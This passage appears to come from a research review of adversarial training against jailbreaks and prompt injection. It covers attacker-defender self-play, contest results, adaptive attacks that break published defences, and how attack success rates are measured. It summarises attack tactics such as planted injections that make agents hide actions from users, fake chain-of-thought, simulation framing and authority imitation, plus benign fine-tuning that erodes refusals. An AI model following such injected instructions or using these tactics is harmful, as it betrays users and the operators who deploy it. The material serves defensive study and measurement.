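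AdvGame, the Meta method with separate attacker and defender networks, did better in Paulus and colleagues' own tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on WildJailbreak requests for at most 1,000 steps of 32 requests each. Against Qwen, attacks from the HarmBench test set succeeded 31.6% of the time before training, 16.8% after Self-RedTeam and 4.7% after AdvGame. AdvGame also cut the success rates of two automated methods that keep rewording a jailbreak until it works, from 45.0% and 48.8% to 7.2% and 10.0%. Computer-optimised strings still worked against AdvGame in 25.3% of cases, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. This weaker result is unsurprising because AdvGame trains only on readable text.

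Qwen stayed useful after training. Its general knowledge score did not change, its score on a set of hard user questions rose from 55.5 to 61.3, and the share of harmless jailbreak-style requests it answered fell only from 100% to 94.4%. Llama's share fell much further, from 98.8% to 69.9%, even though it improved on another over-refusal test. Paulus and colleagues describe the overall loss of compliance as slight, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama.

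The two methods differ in their judges, rewards, learning algorithms and number of networks, so we can't tell from the gap between them which choice mattered. To test the choices in AdvGame separately, Paulus and colleagues removed parts of it one at a time, again on Qwen. The first three columns give attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" | Hard user questions |
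|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No moving average of the models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

A learning attacker helped, most of all on WildJailbreak, but the pairwise judge and the moving averages made a bigger difference on every attack set. A lab that replaced its fixed attacker with a learning one but kept an unreliable judge could easily end up with a weaker defender.

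None of these comparisons settles whether simultaneous training is better than repeated rounds, because the alternative in each case was a fixed attacker or a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI's self-play comparison for GPT-Red has the same limit. Wang and colleagues' method alternates, giving attacker and defender eight training steps each before new attacks are drawn, and it also beat a fixed attacker. The evidence supports refreshing the attacks as the defender changes, but there is much less evidence about how often to do so. The
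 choice affects training time, since self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks when neither version used demonstrations.

### More attacks and a weaker defender

If attacks are useful training data, an attacker that finds more of them should produce a stronger defender. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested this with two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn to write prompt injections by reinforcement learning.

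Each attacker trained for 250 steps on the same 560 AI-agent tasks, separately against frozen copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once on Qwen, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and it collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282. He and colleagues then trained a defender on each collection, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning.

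They tested the defenders on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks not used in training. One was a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two searched for a working injection, with about 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks ended with the agent hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks. The last column is for PIPETTE, the attacker that He and colleagues designed in response.

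| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B:** attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Hijacked after fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B:** attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Hijacked after fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In the second row, injections succeeded on 19 tasks against the Qwen defender trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 11 for the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The larger collection also produced the worse defender in both Llama setups, but the better one when Qwen was trained by fine-tuning.

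Forty tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion. Three of the four differences amount to only one or two tasks each, which could easily be chance. If the choice of attacker made no difference, at least three of the four comparisons would still go against PISmith about 31% of the time.

The gap of eight tasks is stronger evidence. Both defenders faced the same 40 tasks, so how strong it is depends on how many tasks they both lost, which the published totals don't show. If one defender's 11 losses were all among the other's 19, a split that lopsided would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If they lost no tasks in common, the figure would be about 20%.

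A difference in usefulness may also explain part of the gap. On clean tasks, the Qwen defender trained on PISmith's attacks completed 59 of 97, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's completed 53. An agent that completes fewer tasks gives an injection fewer chances to succeed, which may account for some of the second defender's apparent robustness.

He and colleagues chose tasks on which simpler attacks had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B, because a search of 250 attempts takes too much compute to run on all 420 tasks in their wider test. The rates therefore don't measure everyday risk.

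### Mode collapse

He and colleagues attribute their result to mode collapse, in which an attacker narrows to a few tricks. This happens because the attacker earns the same reward for repeating a trick as for finding a new one, and repetition is more reliable. If the attacker succeeds on one agent task by claiming that the task is already finished, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use that claim on all of them. The collection can then grow by thousands of attacks while covering the same few weaknesses.

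RL-Hammer and PISmith both include a bonus for variety, but the bonuses measure variety in the text of the attacks. RL-Hammer reports that its attacker earned the bonus by changing capital letters and wording or by adding irrelevant sentences. PISmith gives a reward for less predictable wording but cuts it sharply once the attacker starts to succeed, which is when the attacks become less varied.

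The Self-RedTeam paper measured mode collapse more directly, using GPT-4o to sort an attacker's jailbreaks into 35 known tactics. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender trained at the same time, no tactic exceeded 30%. Training the defender thus discourages repetition without an explicit bonus for variety. Training GPT-Red against several defenders served a similar purpose.

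PIPETTE keeps the defender frozen and changes the reward instead. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An algorithm called sparse dictionary learning then compresses thousands of these descriptions into 32 recurring strategies, from which each description can be rebuilt as a combination of a few. When a new attack arrives, another model grades how completely the known strategies explain it. With that grade $E$ between 0 and 1, and $a$ equal to 1 if the attack worked and 0 otherwise, the bonus is

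$$r_{\text{cov}} = a\,(1-E)$$

A working attack that the known strategies explain almost completely, with $E = 0.9$, earns a bonus of 0.1, while one they barely explain, with $E = 0.2$, earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original, so the attacker can't collect the bonus by writing nonsense. The program rebuilds the list of strategies every 25 steps and keeps the old entries, which stops the attacker from returning to a trick after a pause.

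The same grade can test the explanation. If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its growing collection should explain unfamiliar attacks increasingly well. He et al. tested this with the fixed chat-formatting attacks from their evaluation. RL-Hammer's grade levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine measurements. PIPETTE's grade reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

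Defenders trained on PIPETTE's attacks did best in all four setups. This means that the number of attacks alone is a poor guide to how useful a collection is for training. It doesn't mean that a small, varied collection beats a large one, because PIPETTE's collections were also the largest. He and colleagues acknowledge that the three attackers also sampled attacks differently, that nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and that poor coverage may not be the only cause of the weaker defenders.

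This result and the Egida experiment, where volume mattered more than variety, can both be right, although they appear to conflict. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared sets of at most a few thousand pairs built from fixed templates, and the same refusal is an adequate answer to almost every style of jailbreak. The experiment by He and colleagues compared thousands of attacks from models that had been rewarded for repeating themselves, and an agent under attack has to carry on with a different task each time. Variety may matter more once a model has learned the easy part from the first few thousand examples, but nobody has tested both kinds of attack in one experiment.

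### Keeping the agent useful

Training on a better collection of attacks still made the agents less useful. Llama completed 39 of 97 clean tasks before training, but 29 when fine-tuned on PIPETTE's attacks and 34 when trained with reinforcement learning instead. He et al. therefore also changed how they trained the defender.

Their method uses something that the developer knows during training and the agent will never know in use, namely which words are the injection. As the agent writes its response, the program computes how likely each token would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection, and how likely if it had been told to obey it. With $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ for these probabilities, each token earns a credit based on

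$$r_{\text{tok}} = \log\frac{p^{+}}{p^{-}}$$

If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.2 under the second, the ratio is 3 and the value is about 1.1. A token that fits the injected instruction better gets a negative value. These values distinguish an agent that gave up from one that obeyed the injection, which a single score for the whole attempt does not do. The agent also learns to check, before each action, whether the latest text contains instructions and whether its next step serves the user's request.

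With the whole method, Llama completed 40 of 97 clean tasks and Qwen 63, compared with 39 and 60 before any training. The robustness held under the stronger of the two searches, which hijacked the original Llama on 7 of the 40 hard tasks, a version trained with Meta-SecAlign on 5, and the PIPETTE version on 1. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the number of hijacked tasks fell from 28 to 2, but the agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks under attack (36 instead of 39). OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had been the most vulnerable, and was hijacked on 37 tasks before this training and 4 afterwards.

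A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, using standard instructions that gave no hints about how PIPETTE works. A stronger attacker with a larger budget would probably find more successful attacks.

### When the judge shares the defender's blind spot

Most of these methods need a judge or reward model, which usually comes from the same kind of training as the defender. If both miss the same type of harm, a harmful answer is recorded as a successful defence and rewarded, so training makes that answer more likely.

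Wang and colleagues compared selecting the most effective attacks with a reward model against selecting them with the defender's own probabilities. The reward model had learned from the same preference data as the defender, so it could easily have the same gaps. The Mistral model trained on its selections was weaker against three of four attack types. For example, direct requests succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the defender's probabilities were used.

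That advantage depends on tuning. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each version's responses with the original model's on 60 prompts. The version with the reward model won 76.7% of the time. The alternative won 83.3% of the time with $\alpha = 0.2$, but between 65% and 75% with the five other values they tried. So it beat the version with the reward model at only one of six settings, and they chose that setting using the same measure that the paper reports.

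AdvGame shows that the rewards logged during training can make a worse judge look like the better choice. When the judge scored single responses instead of comparing pairs, the rewards looked better for both attacker and defender, but the finished defender was clearly worse on every attack set.

Self-RedTeam reports three checks on whether its gains came from exploiting WildGuard. A model trained with another developer's judge improved further on 8 of 11 measures, even though WildGuard did much of the scoring. Other judges scored the adaptive attacks, and there were also gains on tests with labels fixed in advance. These checks make simple exploitation of one judge unlikely, but they can't rule out an error that all the judges share, which is quite possible among models trained on similar data.

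People could judge the answers instead, but they disagree too. Five of the Egida researchers labelled answers to 1,000 requests, with three labels for each. Excluding the cases they marked as uncertain, they agreed with Llama Guard 3 about 78% of the time and with one another about 75%. Agreement was lower on misinformation than on weapons or cybercrime. Building a more accurate judge for the contested topics would therefore first require a clearer definition of harm.

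### How easily later training undoes it

A defender that passes every test when it is finished may become less safe with further training. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that further preference training on as few as ten harmless pairs can substantially weaken a model's refusals. The affected models included several OpenAI models that customers can fine-tune.

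This matters even where nobody has bad intentions, because companies routinely adapt models. Screening the new training data for harmful text would not catch the problem, so a provider would have to test each customised model's behaviour. The original model's robustness figure is a poor guide to the adapted version. The finding also suggests that refusal training changes a fairly general tendency to refuse, which a little training in the other direction can reverse. Tülu 3 had shown a milder form of this within a single pipeline, when its safety scores slipped during the stages after fine-tuning.

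### AI agents that design the training

In all the work described so far, people designed the training. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents acted as researchers and devised post-training to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

Anthropic scored each method by the share of the remaining safety gap it closed. For example, raising a model's safe behaviour from 60% to 90% of cases closes 30 of the missing 40 points, or 75% of the gap. By this measure, the agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. The agents improved the safety scores while preserving the model's other capabilities. Their best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and remained effective in Petri, an audit that tests a model's behaviour over multi-turn conversations.

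The study is about post-training in general, and jailbreaks were only one of the ten failures. It is relevant here because much of the work in the experiments above went into choosing data mixes, rewards and settings such as $\alpha$, and agents can try far more combinations than people can. Trying more combinations also makes it easier to find a method that suits the benchmark rather than the underlying problem, so tests that the agents never see become more important.

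Anthropic acknowledges that audits like Petri are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that it did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Given the results of Yoon and colleagues, the second limit is the more serious one, because production models go through a lot of such training. Anthropic has released the software so that others can run the agents on their own models.

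### From small models to frontier pipelines

The models in these training experiments have between 3 and 72 billion parameters, where their sizes are published. In this range, size seems to matter less than which developer made the model. After training on 1,000 Egida pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the developers' reports to explain this. After AdvGame training, Qwen still answered harmless requests, but Llama refused almost a third of one set of them. A result that differs this much between two small open models gives little basis for predicting what a frontier model will do.

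Some trends with model size are encouraging. Self-RedTeam's average improvement on tests of refusing harmful requests rose from 33% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen to 45% for the 14-billion-parameter version, and PIPETTE worked on a 27-billion-parameter model. But a model that starts out safer has less to gain, as Wang and colleagues found with Llama 3, and current frontier models start out much safer than any of these.

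The experiments also add safety training as a separate stage on a finished model, with no further training afterwards. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks during reinforcement learning, alongside many other tasks that changed the same parameters. An effect that is large when safety is the only thing being trained could shrink in that mixture. It could also last longer, because the model would keep training on attacks while it learned everything else. The small experiments don't show which of these would happen.

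The mechanisms are more likely than the percentages to carry over to larger models. Rewarding an attacker only for success encourages it to repeat itself, whatever its size, and OpenAI's first self-play runs had the same problem. A judge's errors remain exploitable as models grow, and may become more so because more capable models are better at finding them.

Anthropic has tested whether results from a small experiment carry over to production, though on a different problem. In April 2026, nine AI agents searched for better ways to train a model without correct labels, on a scale where 1.0 means doing as well as training with them. A method tuned by people had scored 0.23. After 800 combined hours and about $18,000, the agents' best method scored 0.97, Anthropic reported. It also scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks, neither of which had been used to develop it. The method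 produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure.

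## What outsiders find when they attack released models

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of training on attacks, but most use small models. Outsiders who attack released models can test the systems people use, with attacks the developer did not choose, but they rarely know how the developer trained those systems.

### Two public contests

Much of the public evidence about agents comes from Gray Swan's Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by making AI models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025, sponsored by several labs and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest limited to indirect injections.

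| | 2025 agent contest | Indirect injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Each scenario in the 2025 contest gave an agent simulated tools and a set of rules. An agent acting as a medical clerk, for example, was allowed to open only the current user's records. Contestants tried to make the agent break its rules, either by talking to it or by planting text in material it would read. They did not know which model they were attacking. Every model failed repeatedly, and on every type of behaviour the contest targeted.

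Attacks using planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks through conversation. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as unauthorised changes to files, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are higher than the 3.4% in the table because they measure success per session instead of per attempt.

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single query broke each model's rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten queries the rate was close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Because Gray Swan chose attacks that had already worked, these rates apply to someone who has a good collection of attacks, and a newcomer would succeed less often.

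The second contest was harder for attackers. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent e-mail, and the injection succeeded if the assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

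Gemini 2.5 Pro came last even though Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on many thousands of successful injections. The model was weakest at operating a computer from screenshots, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded. Google's published account of the training deals with tools such as e-mail, so the training may have included fewer injections that appear on a screen. But Gemini 2.5 Pro would have come last even without the computer-use scenarios.

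When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison is biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because 344 of the attacks were selected because they had worked on it. But even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the other attacks also worked.

The organisers also included Meta's SecAlign-70B, an open model trained on preference pairs to resist injections. They kept up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, leaving 217 against SecAlign-70B and 44 against Opus 4.5, even though SecAlign-70B could not be tested in the computer-use scenarios. This kind of training evidently did not make an older open model as resistant as the best closed ones.

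The ranking is only approximate. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and the organisers switched off reasoning in most of the models but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest was also not fully independent of the labs, since Anthropic proposed it and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. However, the models were anonymous to contestants, and most models attracted a similar number of attackers.

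More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, score about the same on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Across all the models, the correlation between the science score and attack success was weak and could easily have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its general ability. This is plausible, but the paper does not compare the recipes, so readers can't tell which part of the training helped.

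### Attacks that work on more than one model

In both contests, attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the 276 attacks collected against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15% to 50% of attacks in the 2025 contest transferred between models.

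A few templates worked across several scenarios and models with only a few words changed. The most versatile one presents the agent's whole situation as a simulation. It succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Fake chain-of-thought attacks, a type that GPT-Red also discovered, had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, but that rate was 4.3%, only slightly higher than several others.

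The transfer results matter for training because a lab that collects attacks against a weak model will get plenty of them, but few may work against a stronger one. The attacks that work against the strongest model are the scarcest and probably the most useful.

Labs can also train on contest attacks. After the second contest, Gray Swan gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full set to UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. This should help the labs fix the weaknesses. But it also makes a lab's later success against the same attacks, such as GPT-5.6's perfect score on human attacks from a 2025 competition, weaker evidence than success against attacks the lab has never seen.

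### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Contestants in the Arena attack whichever model the site gives them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but most of the defences came from elsewhere.

The researchers automated their attacks with a loop in which a program proposes attacks, scores how well they worked and uses the promising ones to write the next batch. They ran this loop with reinforcement learning, with gradients, and with an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attacks. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

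| Type of defence | Name | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |
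| | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. For Meta-SecAlign, the figure was about 2% on AgentDojo, using that benchmark's fixed attacks. The evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time on the same benchmark. Meta-SecAlign's developers had themselves found that adaptive attacks could still work, and had not claimed to have solved the problem.

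The reinforcement-learning attacker beat the trained defences mostly by imitating messages from a higher-ranked source. The models had learned to resist the injections in their training data without learning the general rule that text from a web page or a document has no authority.

Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered pictures also failed against new attacks. Only training that searched for new attacks as the model changed made classifiers meaningfully robust, and then only against the type of attack used in training. The three trained defences relied on weaker or more static attacks, so their failure doesn't show that self-play like OpenAI's for GPT-Red would also fail. If anything, their failure supports OpenAI's use of an attacker that keeps learning.

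The main objection to applying these results to commercial products is that most of the defences were academic prototypes, each tested separately. A lab can combine training with filters, monitoring and limits on what an agent may do, and can ban users who repeatedly attempt attacks. The attackers also had the unusual advantages of ample computing power and access to filters' confidence scores, which a deployed filter need not reveal. The study tests whether each defence can be broken, but does not try to measure how much effort that takes.

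The objection is fair, but two results limit it. Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, failed about as badly as the academic filters when used with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues also say that their attacks got through when they combined several filters.

Human attackers did well with much less information. They succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares hundreds of people working collectively with one program, and GPT-Red has since outperformed human red-teamers in OpenAI's tests.

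### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested whether each generation of Google's open Gemma models was safer than the last, as might be expected if a lab keeps adding attacks to its training. The study used a program that evolves jailbreaks. The program sorts attacks into a grid by strategy, disguise and type of harm, and keeps only the best attack in each cell so that its collection doesn't fill with variations on one trick. It then alters and combines these attacks for 200 rounds.

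Mitra ran the program three times on each model. A small judge model classified each answer by whether it was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved attacks: harmful answer | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Evolved attacks: any answer except a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Plain harmful requests: harmful answer | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

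The first version of the paper, from June, used the second row as its attack success rate, which gave 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4. In November, Mitra published a correction that counts an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful. This lowered the rates by half or more but did not change the order of the models. Many non-refusals were relevant to the request but harmless, as a safe completion would be.

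Gemma 3 was thus more vulnerable than its predecessor, and Gemma 4 was less vulnerable than both. All three runs on Gemma 3 gave higher rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but with only three runs per model, even perfect separation can't reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The results for Gemma 2 also varied widely, from 9.7% to 30.6%. The judge is another weak point, since a larger model agreed with it on only 34 of 46 answers that the judge had called harmful.

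Mitra suspects that Gemma 3 lost some of its safety training when Google redesigned the family to handle images. Other possible causes are a different mix of training data, a change in preference training, or greater capability, which gives the search more to exploit. Each generation Mitra tested was also larger than the last. Mitra doesn't have the training details needed to choose between these explanations, and Google's public training summary for Gemma 4 doesn't include them.

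The improvement in Gemma 4 was also uneven. The success rate for cybercrime fell from 83.3% in Gemma 3 to 1.9%, while the rate for misinformation fell only from 79.6% to 52.8%. This could be because Google concentrated its safety training on cybercrime, but outsiders can't confirm that.

Attacks evolved against one model generation rarely worked on another, succeeding between 1.4% and 7.9% of the time. The Arena results appear to show the opposite, but the two studies measured transfer differently. Mitra replayed every attack, including those that had failed on the original model, while Dziemian and colleagues replayed only successful ones. Mitra's attacks also came from a program that adapts closely to a single target, whereas people may be more likely to find tricks that work across models.

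### Tests of late-2026 models

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest on indirect injections, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) asked Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, how models had changed. In the first contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some open Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but skilled attackers could usually do it within about a day.

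Fredrikson said that labs have since made their models much more robust. Attacking an agent also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The best contestant on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Prizes have also grown, which is useful because success rates could fall without any improvement in the models if the strongest attackers lose interest.

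Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has the newest results, from a contest in which people attacked 24 models between 16 and 27 November 2026. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). This spread is even wider than in the earlier injection contest. Comparing the two contests can't show whether models have improved, because the models, tasks and attackers all changed.

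The tracker also reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A determined attacker would try more than once and so poses a higher risk than these rates suggest. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the results harder to game but also harder for others to check. The company also works for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks.

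*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Cost is a helpful measure because it accounts for an attacker's persistence, which a success rate per attempt leaves out. The companies behind Claude and GPT also came out ahead in the injection contest, where a different tester used a different kind of attack.

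A model that withstands one set of tests may still fail another. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, which tests agents doing office work, is the only known benchmark to record any successful attacks against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from finding failures that others miss.

Automated testing tools can also miss many attacks. *GreyZone* (2026) tested four commercial and open red-teaming services on ten agent applications with 46 known attack scenarios. Together, the services covered only 18 of the scenarios. A company that relied on all four could receive a reassuring report about an application with serious flaws because the tools never tried the right attack.

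### Whether training, a filter or monitoring stopped the attack

Suppose a contestant plants the line about penguins in a restaurant review, and the agent returns an ordinary summary. The model may have ignored the line, as it was trained to do. But a filter may have removed the line before the model read it, or a classifier may have sent the request to a different model. The contestant sees the same summary in all three cases. If a monitor blocks the response instead, the contestant may see only an error or a refusal, which the model could also have produced itself.

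The design of the test can rule out some of these possibilities. For the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run, so the success rates come close to measuring the models alone. Kahn reports that every public model in the relaunched Arena runs with its guardrails on. FAR.AI also tests each model's safeguards as a whole. These results are more relevant to customers, but a lab could improve them by adding a better filter without changing the model's training. Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 with and without separate detectors showed that the difference can be large.

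Outsiders can run the weights of open models themselves, without hidden filters, so any resistance they find comes from the model. But they still can't separate the effects of training on attacks from those of the rest of post-training, and have to guess from what the lab has published. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study of open models, found that Llama models did much worse against attacks spread over several turns than against single prompts, while a small Gemma 3 model was more balanced. It explicitly linked the Llama result to Meta's decision to leave much of the safety work to developers, and the Gemma result to Google's emphasis on safety protocols. Such inferences are uncertain, since in Mitra's results a larger Gemma 3 model was the most vulnerable of its family.

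Safeguards that do well in testing also give less protection against deliberate misuse when the model is open. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Resistance to prompt injections is different, because an honest company that builds an agent on an open model, such as an e-mail assistant, wants to keep it.

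The strength of the attack also affects what a result means. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* put harmful questions about terrorism to 23 open and four closed models, without jailbreaks or second attempts, so its figures are a lower bound on what a persistent user could obtain. Contestants in the injection contest, by contrast, could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A real attacker might be able to adapt over several turns, which the contest did not allow.

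Gray Swan runs private contests for the labs in which outsiders sometimes attack models with the guardrails removed. Comparing those results with the public ones could help show how much resistance comes from the model itself and how much from the safeguards around it. But participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public learns the results only if the lab and Gray Swan decide to publish them.

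## What the robustness figures measure

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attack success rates ranged from 0.05% to almost 50%, depending on the attacks. All of these figures can be right, because an attack success rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each estimate is valid.

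A red-teaming test meets the first condition only if it specifies what counts as success, what range of harmful goals it covers and what the attacker may do. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. A red-teaming test fails the second condition if the judge model makes mistakes or if the test prompts don't represent the harmful goals it covers.

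Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming does not need an attack success rate, since one working attack proves a flaw. The rate matters when a lab uses it to show that its model is safer than another, or that training on attacks worked.

### Attempts and cases

Suppose that every attempt to hijack an agent has a 0.5% chance of success, whatever the scenario. If $p$ is that chance, an attacker who makes $n$ independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

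$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 100 attempts, this comes to 39%. A second agent could be completely safe in nine tenths of the scenarios and have a 5% chance of failing per attempt in the rest. Its average failure rate per attempt would also be 0.5%.

| Attempts per scenario | Risk spread evenly | Risk in a tenth of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 10.0% |

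Readers can't distinguish these two agents from a single average per attempt. The first agent will eventually fail in every scenario, while the second agent's rate levels off near 10%, and its developer could look for what the weak scenarios have in common.

Real models differ in the same way. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers the July version of the model behind the company's assistant, and includes a test by Gray Swan with up to 100 different injections per target. The last column below shows what the rate for 100 attacks would be if every target were equally vulnerable. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded published rates for one attack.

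| Model | 1 attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 100 attacks, if risk were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 6.1% | 31.8% | 66.6% | Almost 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.3% | 3.2% | 23.8% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 6.5% | 30.8% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 9.6% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 9.4% | 45.5% | 63% |

Muse Spark 1.0 failed often, but its failures were concentrated on some targets, and about a third of the targets withstood 100 attacks. Version 1.1's failures were spread almost evenly across targets, so its failure rate would probably keep rising with more attempts. The new version looks 20 times as robust as the old one after one attack, but less than three times as robust after 100.

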